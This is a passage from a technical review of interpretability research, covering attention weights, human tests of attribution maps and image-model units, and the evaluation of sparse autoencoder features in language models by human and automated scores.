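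In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. At detecting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with its own learned weights and 0.753 with the original model's weights. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the simpler model scored only 0.503 with weights from one of these. The original weights also scored much higher than these alternative weights on both sentiment tasks, but the two tied on a task about anemia. Learned attention therefore carries some information about which words matter. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that attention can differ from other measures of a word's influence.

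*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparser in language models without raising their original training loss, and finds that fewer attention heads and connections then carry out a task. It warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a particular word and measured its attention just before it answered. When the model was most inclined to say the word, its attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 if it went on to use the word and 0.012 if it didn't. Those averages cover all the attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

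### Do the maps help people?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants to test six kinds of attribution map, and analyzed about 240 people in each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps, so they had to learn something general about the model. They went through this cycle three times. One control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the image, made without using the model.

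In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Three kinds of map helped significantly, and the best was Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. The second task used leaves from two plant families, and the best maps were plain gradient maps, which were among the least useful for the huskies. In the third task, the model had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes. It was wrong on half the images, and none of the maps helped.

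Colin and colleagues think the first two results differ because the model used image features of different sizes. Gradient maps break up a large area such as snow into specks, while Grad-CAM is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. If so, the right amount of concentration depends on what the model responds to.

Colin and colleagues checked whether automatic scores could have predicted the results. Their main faithfulness score removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the model's confidence falls. It correlated only weakly, and possibly negatively, with usefulness. They measured complexity by the size of each map after JPEG compression, which, unlike entropy, depends on how the highlighted pixels are arranged. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky task, but there was no clear result in the leaf task, and the fox maps were no more complex than the others.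 With six methods per task, even the husky correlation is based on very little data.

The visual similarity between the two categories' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A map can show that the model used a fox's ear without showing what about the ear mattered, which is little help when both species have similar ears. This predictor had exceptions too. One method's maps helped with the leaves even though its highlighted regions looked more alike than those in most of the fox maps.

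Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, used a more practical task. They asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a classifier had labeled images correctly. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence, and some also saw an attribution map or the three most similar training images from the predicted category. The researchers had altered some of the images to fool the model. On everyday categories, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the similar images. On dog breeds, they were right 61.7% of the time with the confidence alone and 56.7% with one of the two attribution methods.

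The maps helped more when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. On everyday categories, accuracy rose from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8% with a map. But a map that highlighted the main object without using the classifier helped about as much as the real attribution maps, so the benefit may not have come from learning how the model worked.

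Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores based on how well a map overlaps a hand-drawn box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were near zero. These scores measure neither faithfulness nor compactness, so the result shows only that highlighting the expected object poorly predicts usefulness.

### Sparsity and correctness in 2026

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tests sparsity more directly, in fraud detection and similar work. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's risk score with a bar chart of Shapley values, which divide the score among the inputs by averaging each one's contribution over many combinations of the others. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they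 substitute for the inputs left out of each combination.

The sparsest version had 0.68 times the average odds of a "clear" rating. The version rated clearest, at 1.52 times the average odds, had middling to low sparsity. None of the eight versions significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions compared with showing no explanation, although several made people more confident. Across individual cases, sparser charts were no more likely to be rated clear. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report that sparsity was associated with lower confidence, but their sparsity score falls as a chart becomes sparser, so the direction of this result depends on whether they reversed the score before the analysis.

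In all three of these studies, the maps or charts differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one property. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each with a hidden peak or valley that determined the answer, and a heatmap meant to mark its location. The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one, but otherwise kept the heatmap's appearance the same. A score of the map's concentration alone would therefore hardly differ between the four groups.

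People predicted the classifier's answers with 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% accuracy, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant, but the drop at 70% is clear. Colin and colleagues' weak result for faithfulness therefore doesn't mean correctness is unimportant to people. Their faithfulness score may have measured correctness badly, or other differences between the maps may have hidden its effect.

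Many people performed near chance even with fully correct maps. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used. Ratings of the explanations correlated with participants' accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps, so asking users whether a map made sense would be least informative when the map was wrong.

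## Image-model features judged by people

Attribution maps show which parts of an input mattered to a prediction, but not what the units inside the network respond to. Researchers have tested people's understanding of those units more extensively in image models than in any other kind of network. In these studies, "sparse" can mean that a unit or feature responds to few images, covers a small part of each image, or combines few neurons.

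### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies adapted. One side of the screen shows reference images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows images that activate it least. Participants decide which of two new images in the middle activates the unit strongly. A unit here is a channel of a convolutional network. The channel responds to the same pattern at every position in an image, and its activation is the average over those positions.

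In an experiment with ten people and the network GoogLeNet, participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit, and close to the guessing rate of 50% when there were no references. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who already knew about such networks did no better than laypeople.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to bring out people's best performance, so they took the two images in the middle from the extremes of the unit's activation range. A high score is therefore evidence that people can recognize what activates a unit most strongly, but weaker evidence that they could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

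### Larger networks and sparser units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online workers. The networks had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Scale could have helped, because more units leave less need for superposition and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

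Even that 80% accuracy depended on using extreme images. For two of the networks, the researchers also took the images in the middle from slightly less extreme points in each unit's range, such as the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

Units within a network differed far more than the networks' averages did, so Zimmermann and colleagues could check whether compactness predicted which units people understood. For each unit, they measured the share of positions in an image where it was inactive, averaged over many images, and the share of images in which it was inactive everywhere. For the convolutional networks, they also measured local contrast, which is high when a unit's activation is concentrated in one place. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with people's accuracy for the seven convolutional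 networks.

| Network | Inactive positions | Inactive images | Local contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | −0.13 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| ResNet | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.00 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| CLIP ResNet | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| WideResNet | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The researchers concluded that none of the measures had a meaningful relationship with interpretability. That is clearly right for local contrast, where most of the correlations are slightly negative, but a little too strong for the share of inactive images. Six of the seven correlations for that share are positive, as are those for the study's two vision transformers, and the ones for DenseNet and CLIP ResNet remain significant after a correction for nine tests. Units that respond to fewer images may be slightly easier to understand in some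 networks. However, only the DenseNet and CLIP ResNet correlations exceed 0.3, so someone who used this statistic to find understandable units would often choose the wrong ones.

### Replacing the participants

A much better predictor came from comparing the images themselves. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. For each image in the middle, they take its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the correct image and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

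$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is the only part of the score fitted to the human data, using 5% of the units. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

The score correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80 across individual units and at 0.98 across network averages. The human scores for individual units are noisy because each rests on at most 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that this noise limits the unit-level correlation to about 0.82. Noise therefore can't explain why sparsity did so much worse.

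The score also predicted how well people would do on units that hadn't been tested before. The researchers picked the 42 untested units rated easiest and the 42 rated hardest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then tested 236 people on them. Participants did better on the units rated easiest than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on those rated hardest.

This suggests why sparsity was a weak predictor. People do well at this task when the images that activate a unit look alike and differ from the images that don't. Two units that each respond to one photograph in a thousand are equally sparse, but one may respond only to bicycle wheels and the other to bicycle wheels, lace and spiders' webs.

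Automation let Zimmermann and colleagues compare 835 networks, whose average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The scores correlated at roughly −0.5 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, so better classifiers tended to have units that were harder to understand. In one training run of ResNet-50, the score rose sharply to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colors, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

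They also varied sparsity directly by training sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer and changing the strength of the penalty that keeps features inactive. The layer's own units scored 0.854. L0 here is the average number of active features.

| L0 | Machine Interpretability Score |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 75 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 49 | 0.918 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
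| 35 | 0.918 |

Even the least sparse autoencoder scored 0.038 higher than the original units. Reducing L0 from 233 to 99 added another 0.024, but reducing it further to 35 added almost nothing. Sparse autoencoders brought no clear benefit on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912 and so had little room for improvement.

The researchers warn that networks optimized for the score could score well but remain hard for people to understand. The score also shares any weaknesses of the task it imitates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also proposes automating such judgments, with scores for how clear a feature's example images are and whether they mix several meanings, and checks these scores in user studies.

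### Getting the answer without understanding the unit

A serious weakness of the forced-choice task is that people can sometimes solve it by category. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a monkey detector. A participant can rule out the monkey picture and choose the other one without knowing what pattern the unit responds to.

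In the same team's later control experiment, described earlier, people beat chance even with uninformative references, and by more on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32. This makes small differences between the nine networks in the 2023 study less reliable. It matters less for the broader finding, because accuracy would probably not have dropped so far on less extreme images if people had understood the units well.

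### Neurons against dictionary elements

Colin and colleagues used the task to test whether people understand combinations of neurons better than single neurons. The March 2026 version of their paper reports three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom passed the quality checks. Two experiments used ResNet50 and one used VGG16, an older convolutional network.

They started with 80 neurons from each network and found a matching combination for each one. To do this, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and recorded the activations of its whole layer in a table *A*, with one row per image. They then approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

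$$A \approx Z D^\top$$

Each column of *D* is a dictionary element, a direction that combines several neurons, and *Z* records how strongly each element is present in each image. This is non-negative matrix factorization, for which Hoyer devised his sparsity score. The researchers learned ten elements per neuron and kept the one that was most often strongest across the 300 images. If a neuron responded to both fur and gravel, the factorization could put these in separate elements, and participants would see images of only one.

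Dictionary elements could have been easier to recognize than neurons but irrelevant to the network's decisions, so the researchers estimated how sensitive the output was to each element and each neuron. They found no significant difference in ResNet50. In VGG16, the output was slightly more sensitive to the elements.

In the second and third experiments, the researchers matched the two sets of reference images by label to stop people from solving trials by category. If the strongly activating images showed certain kinds of animal, the researchers looked for weakly activating images with the same labels. When there weren't enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Separate groups of participants did the trials for neurons and for dictionary elements.

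| Network | Categories matched? | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary elements all three times. In ResNet50, the advantage grew from 4.7 points to 8.9 when the categories matched, which suggests that the shortcut had hidden part of it. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that the matching had only partly worked, and they did not measure how well people would do with uninformative references in these experiments. They also built each dictionary from the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, so the results may not carry over to a dictionary for a whole layer.

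Like the rotation tests on AlexNet, the experiments show that the choice of directions matters. Non-negative factorization tends to produce sparse results, but the researchers did not compare sparser factorizations with denser ones, so the experiments do not show that sparsity caused the improvement.

### Less sparse but easier to recognize

Colin and colleagues did, however, measure the sparsity of the dictionary elements themselves. Each element is a list of weights on the layer's neurons, and its Hoyer sparsity is higher when the weight is concentrated on fewer neurons. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, an element spread evenly over about 195 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 166 would score 0.45.

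People recognized ResNet50's elements more often than VGG16's (85.1% to 81.5%). VGG16's directions were sparser, so we would expect the opposite if sparser directions were easier to understand. On single neurons, people's results did not differ significantly between the two networks, although the automated score was slightly higher for VGG16 (89.3% to 87.4%).

The researchers explain this through superposition. They think ResNet50 stores more features than VGG16 and spreads each one over more neurons. Its neurons then respond to mixtures of things, so the network looks less interpretable than it is until a dictionary separates the features. On this account, a low Hoyer score means the neurons are a poor basis for describing the network, not that its features are hard to understand.

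This is plausible, but a comparison of two networks can't establish it. ResNet50 and VGG16 differ in depth, accuracy and much else, and their layers differ in width, which affects Hoyer sparsity. The result is better evidence against a simple rule than for a new one, because a statistic computed on the neuron weights ranked these two networks in the opposite order from people.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

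In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, published in May 2026, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice, so people could no longer answer by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labeled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

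The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes.

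In the pointing task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. A heatmap for that photograph, which they did not see, determined their score. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and let *m* be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - m}{1 - m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

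A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores about 1. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel that is hotter than 90% of the others. If the heatmap is diffuse and its average value lies at the 50th percentile, the click scores 0.90. If a small hot region pulls the average up to the 80th percentile, the click scores 0.75, because more of the image then counts as a miss.

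Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicking does not always average 0.5. Its expected score is $0.75 - 0.5m$, which is 0.50 for the diffuse heatmap and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Random guesses therefore score lower on concentrated features, which matters for the results below.

In the description task, other participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score plausibility, meaning how well each description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was strongest. Descriptions paired with unrelated features scored about 0.19. The researchers also scored agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives the median plausibility and agreement scores and the average confidence, based on the 377 participants who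 passed the quality checks.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size, on all three measures of understanding. The pointing and description scores correlated with each other at 0.80 or more, even though the tasks had little in common.

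The number of active features (L0) can't explain these differences, because every autoencoder kept exactly 38 features active per patch, while pointing scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six models. The autoencoders' quality doesn't explain them well either. One possible sign of quality is the share of features that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. This share was largest for DINOv2, at 84%, and smallest for CLIP, at 50%, yet people understood CLIP's features better.

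### Concentrated heatmaps

People's performance did track how concentrated the heatmaps were. Colin and colleagues computed the Hoyer sparsity of each feature's heatmaps and averaged it for each model. The averages correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with the plausibility of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. When a feature covers one small region, such as an animal's ear, people have something definite to look at, but when it covers half the scene, they have to guess what the highlighted parts have in common.

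These are the strongest correlations between a compactness statistic and human performance in any of the studies so far, but they are based on six data points. The paper calls them Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. But rankings of six models without ties can't produce a value of 0.91 or 0.99, so these are probably ordinary correlations, which one or two unusual models can strongly affect.

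Other properties of the models varied along with concentration. Models that represented objects as similar in ways that matched people's broad judgments also had more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one of the two data sets tested. The researchers acknowledge that six models are too few to tell whether concentration or this match with people's judgments explains the difference.

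Participants saw the heatmaps as part of the explanation, and the researchers also used them to score the clicks and to choose which parts of the photographs to compare for the plausibility score. A more concentrated heatmap might therefore improve the scores by giving participants a better hint or by making the scoring more precise. The bias in the pointing formula works in the other direction, so it can't have produced the correlation. Agreement is the measure least affected by this problem because its scoring used only the words people wrote, and it had the weakest of the three correlations.

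Colin and colleagues tested part of this concern by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method. ViT-B stayed first and SigLIP fell to last, but DINOv3 and CLIP moved ahead of ViT-S. The new scores correlated at 0.71 with the old ones, which is not statistically significant for six models. They did not report whether concentration measured with the second method predicts people's performance equally well.

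All three correlations also compare averages for whole models, so they don't show that people better understand the more concentrated features within a model. The nearest test within models is the 2023 comparison with local contrast, in which Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship. That test used single units, a different measure and the forced-choice task, so it doesn't contradict the newer result. But there is no direct evidence that heatmap concentration would help someone choose which features of a model to inspect.

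By contrast, none of the correlations between people's performance and the models' performance was statistically significant. For accuracy on ImageNet, the correlations with the three measures of understanding ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so these results don't establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability and capability are largely independent. The comparison of 835 networks, which used the automated score on single units, found a moderate negative relationship between the two. Models that perform better don't seem to have more understandable features, and their features may be somewhat less understandable.

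### Same formula, different lists

The two studies by Colin and colleagues calculated Hoyer sparsity from different lists of numbers, so their opposite results don't contradict each other. One used an element's weights on the neurons in its layer, and the other used a feature's activation across the pixels of an image. In the comparison of ResNet50 and VGG16, the network with lower Hoyer sparsity was easier to understand, while among the six transformers, the models with higher Hoyer sparsity were easier.

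The difference is less surprising given the participants' tasks. They looked at photographs, not neurons, so whether a feature combined 20 neurons or 200 didn't directly affect them, but how much of the photograph it covered affected what they had to look at. Sparsity over neurons might matter more to a researcher who has to trace a feature's connections by hand, but neither study tested that. The claim that "sparse features are interpretable" is therefore too vague to be of much use unless it specifies what is sparse and what people have to do with the features.

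### Confidence

People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, with an average confidence rating of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions, at about 0.3. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, but their own results suggest that its features may only look easy to name.

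A person's confidence can help distinguish correct from incorrect answers about the same network, but it is a poor way to decide which network people understand better. In the 2023 study, when the references were photographs, people's confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost all of the networks. With synthetic references, this held for at most two networks.

### Matching features to human labels

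Experiments with people are expensive, so *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used labels that people had already written. One set of photographs had labels for the attributes of birds, such as belly color, and another had labels for the objects in everyday scenes. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 and looked for features that were active on the images with a given label. They allowed up to three features per label because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

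A feature can match a label without representing it. One autoencoder feature that matched "sports ball" was active on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The researchers therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changed from plain to spotted, or a street scene with the car removed. They kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. If the features matched to "spotted breast" represent it, they should switch on when the spots appear, and the features for "plain breast" should switch off. The perturbation score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed one.

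The researchers varied the dictionary size from 128 features to 4,096. In most of the autoencoders, 32 features could be active per image, so the share of inactive features rose from 75% to more than 99%. As the dictionary grew, its match with the labels generally improved at first, even after correcting for the extra chances of a lucky match. But larger dictionaries could do worse on the edited pictures. In a standard type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. The extra features correlated with the labels but didn't respond properly when the attribute changed.

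The decline was milder with DINOv2, and one type of autoencoder, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on DINOv2's bird images at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best overall compromise.

They also varied the number of active features from 8 to 128 while keeping the dictionary size at 1,024. The best results generally came at 16 or 32. Labels matched much less well with more active features, and reducing the number to 8 did not consistently improve the match. The best number may depend on the images. The bird photographs had about 32 labeled attributes each on average, so an autoencoder limited to 8 active features may have to omit some attributes or combine them.

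No one in this study had to recognize or describe a feature. A feature that people would understand gets no credit if nobody had labeled it, and errors in the labels lower a feature's score. The method did pass a basic test that several scores that are easier to compute failed. One of these, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a feature, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. Another, which measures how well an autoencoder preserves the relationships between images, rated an untrained autoencoder above the trained ones.

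## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

Human tests of language models use words instead of photographs. Chang and colleagues introduced one of the earlier tests, word intrusion, in 2009 for topic models, which group the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes. Participants see several words from one theme and an intruder that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. "Tuesday" is easy to spot in "violin, cello, Tuesday, flute, trumpet", but if a theme has no clear meaning, people have to guess. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues applied the test to sparse word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers that are mostly zero.

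Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they used four short passages that activated it and one, the intruder, that didn't. They highlighted the tokens that activated the feature, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% with the passages that activated the features most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

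Interpretability researchers, at least, can therefore recognize what many of these features respond to. But every autoencoder in the experiment kept 32 features active per token, so the results don't show whether people would have done better with fewer or more.

### Training and L0

A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation vector $x$ at a time, often from the residual stream. It computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

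$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda R(f)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $R$ is a penalty on activity, such as the L1 norm of $f$. Raising $\lambda$ generally lowers L0. TopK autoencoders control L0 directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token. BatchTopK autoencoders keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so L0 equals $k$ on average but can vary from token to token.

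A lower L0 usually means a larger error, because the autoencoder reconstructs the same vector from fewer directions. Researchers often compare training methods by plotting error against L0 and favoring whichever has the lower error at each L0. This comparison assumes that no value of L0 is more correct than another.

### The automated score

A dictionary can contain a million features, too many for people to test, so researchers use language models to do most of the testing. In the version used in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model receives 15 passages that activate a feature, with the activating words marked, and describes what they have in common in at most 30 words. A second model receives only this description and 15 new passages, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of these predictions that are correct. In one example,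 the marked words included "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the description was about words for round shapes. One of the new passages mentioned the "eleventh round" of a sports series, and the second model had to predict whether it activated the feature.

Jin and colleagues also had three people carry out both steps for 30 features. Each wrote descriptions and made 450 predictions, 97.3% of which matched the language model's. Human and model scores for the features correlated at 0.74 on average, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. The correlation may be lower than the match rate suggests because automated scores averaged about 0.92 for the two types of autoencoder tested, which leaves little room for features to differ. The features came from autoencoders with five L0 settings, but 30 features are too few to show whether the agreement depends on L0.

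Paulo and Belrose left out the written descriptions, which can be poor even when a feature is clear. They gave their intruder test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their own. In a smaller comparison, two people's results correlated at 0.87. The people usually did better than the model, so there is little sign that it was using patterns people couldn't see. A faster method, which used a small text-similarity model to compare passages, correlated with people's results at only 0.48.

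Language models can therefore stand in for people on these tasks, but doing well on them is a limited form of understanding. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier experiment in which they replaced features' real activations with ones predicted from descriptions while the model was running. If the descriptions had been complete, the model should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

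The evidence on how the score changes with L0 is indirect. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025, *CE-Bench*) designed a score that doesn't need a language model as judge and compared it with the automated scores of 48 autoencoders in SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The rank correlation was 0.55, rising to 0.68 when they subtracted a term they call sparsity and to 0.71 when they tuned that term's weight on the same autoencoders. The term seems to be the share of active features, since it was lowest for the widest dictionaries. This suggests that sparser autoencoders tend to get higher automated scores, but some of the effect could come from dictionary size instead of L0.

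L0 is not the only influence. When Jin and colleagues compared training methods over the same range of L0, TopK autoencoders averaged 0.876 and BatchTopK autoencoders averaged 0.921.

### Random networks and random features

A high score would be more convincing if features that reflect no learning scored low. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, in the trained models with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and then judged whether highlighted tokens activated them.

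In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores did separate trained from random single-layer transformers in a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues.

A random network can have features that are easy to describe because a token's embedding, even a random one, is the same each time the token appears. The token's identity can survive the random layers, so a feature may fire only on the word "river", which makes it easy to label. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this entropy rose in later layers, as we'd expect if features there represented more abstract properties. In random models, it tended to be lower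 and didn't rise in the same way. The more concentrated features were therefore less informative about what the model had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. With BatchTopK training and an L0 of 160, these features had an average automated score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

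This is weaker evidence against the automated score than it may seem. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when each feature is active, which is all the automated score depends on. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Still, the result for nearly fixed directions shows that an autoencoder's features can be easy to describe even if it has not found the directions the model uses.

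Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether autoencoders find the right directions, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Real models may be easier in one way, since 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions, but they are probably harder in another, since their features are correlated and the artificial ones were independent.

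Even if the automated score measures something useful, it may be too imprecise for the comparisons researchers make with it. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) computed the score five times on one autoencoder and estimated that two single-run scores have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. He also took four versions of an autoencoder that differed in one setting and trained each three times. Only seven of the 34 measurements he examined could distinguish differences between the versions from chance variation, and the automated score was not one of them.

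Chanin couldn't check the automated score against artificial data, because artificial features have no meaning to describe in words. He could check some other tests in SAEBench. On one of these, which measures how well an autoencoder helps remove a spurious correlation, a perfect set of features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder may change its features when it is held to a lower L0. The case for a low L0 assumes that it will instead choose the most important features. For example, the token "Canada" might activate features for countries, North America, nouns and words that start with C. If the autoencoder can use only two features, it can reduce its error by combining several of these properties into one direction.

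Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this with artificial data made from five perpendicular features, with two active at a time on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. The directions for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, those directions picked up a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, this could mean that a feature for French poetry includes a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

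A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the correct feature directions had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing the two on a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too low mixed all of the features, while setting it too high mixed some but left many correct.

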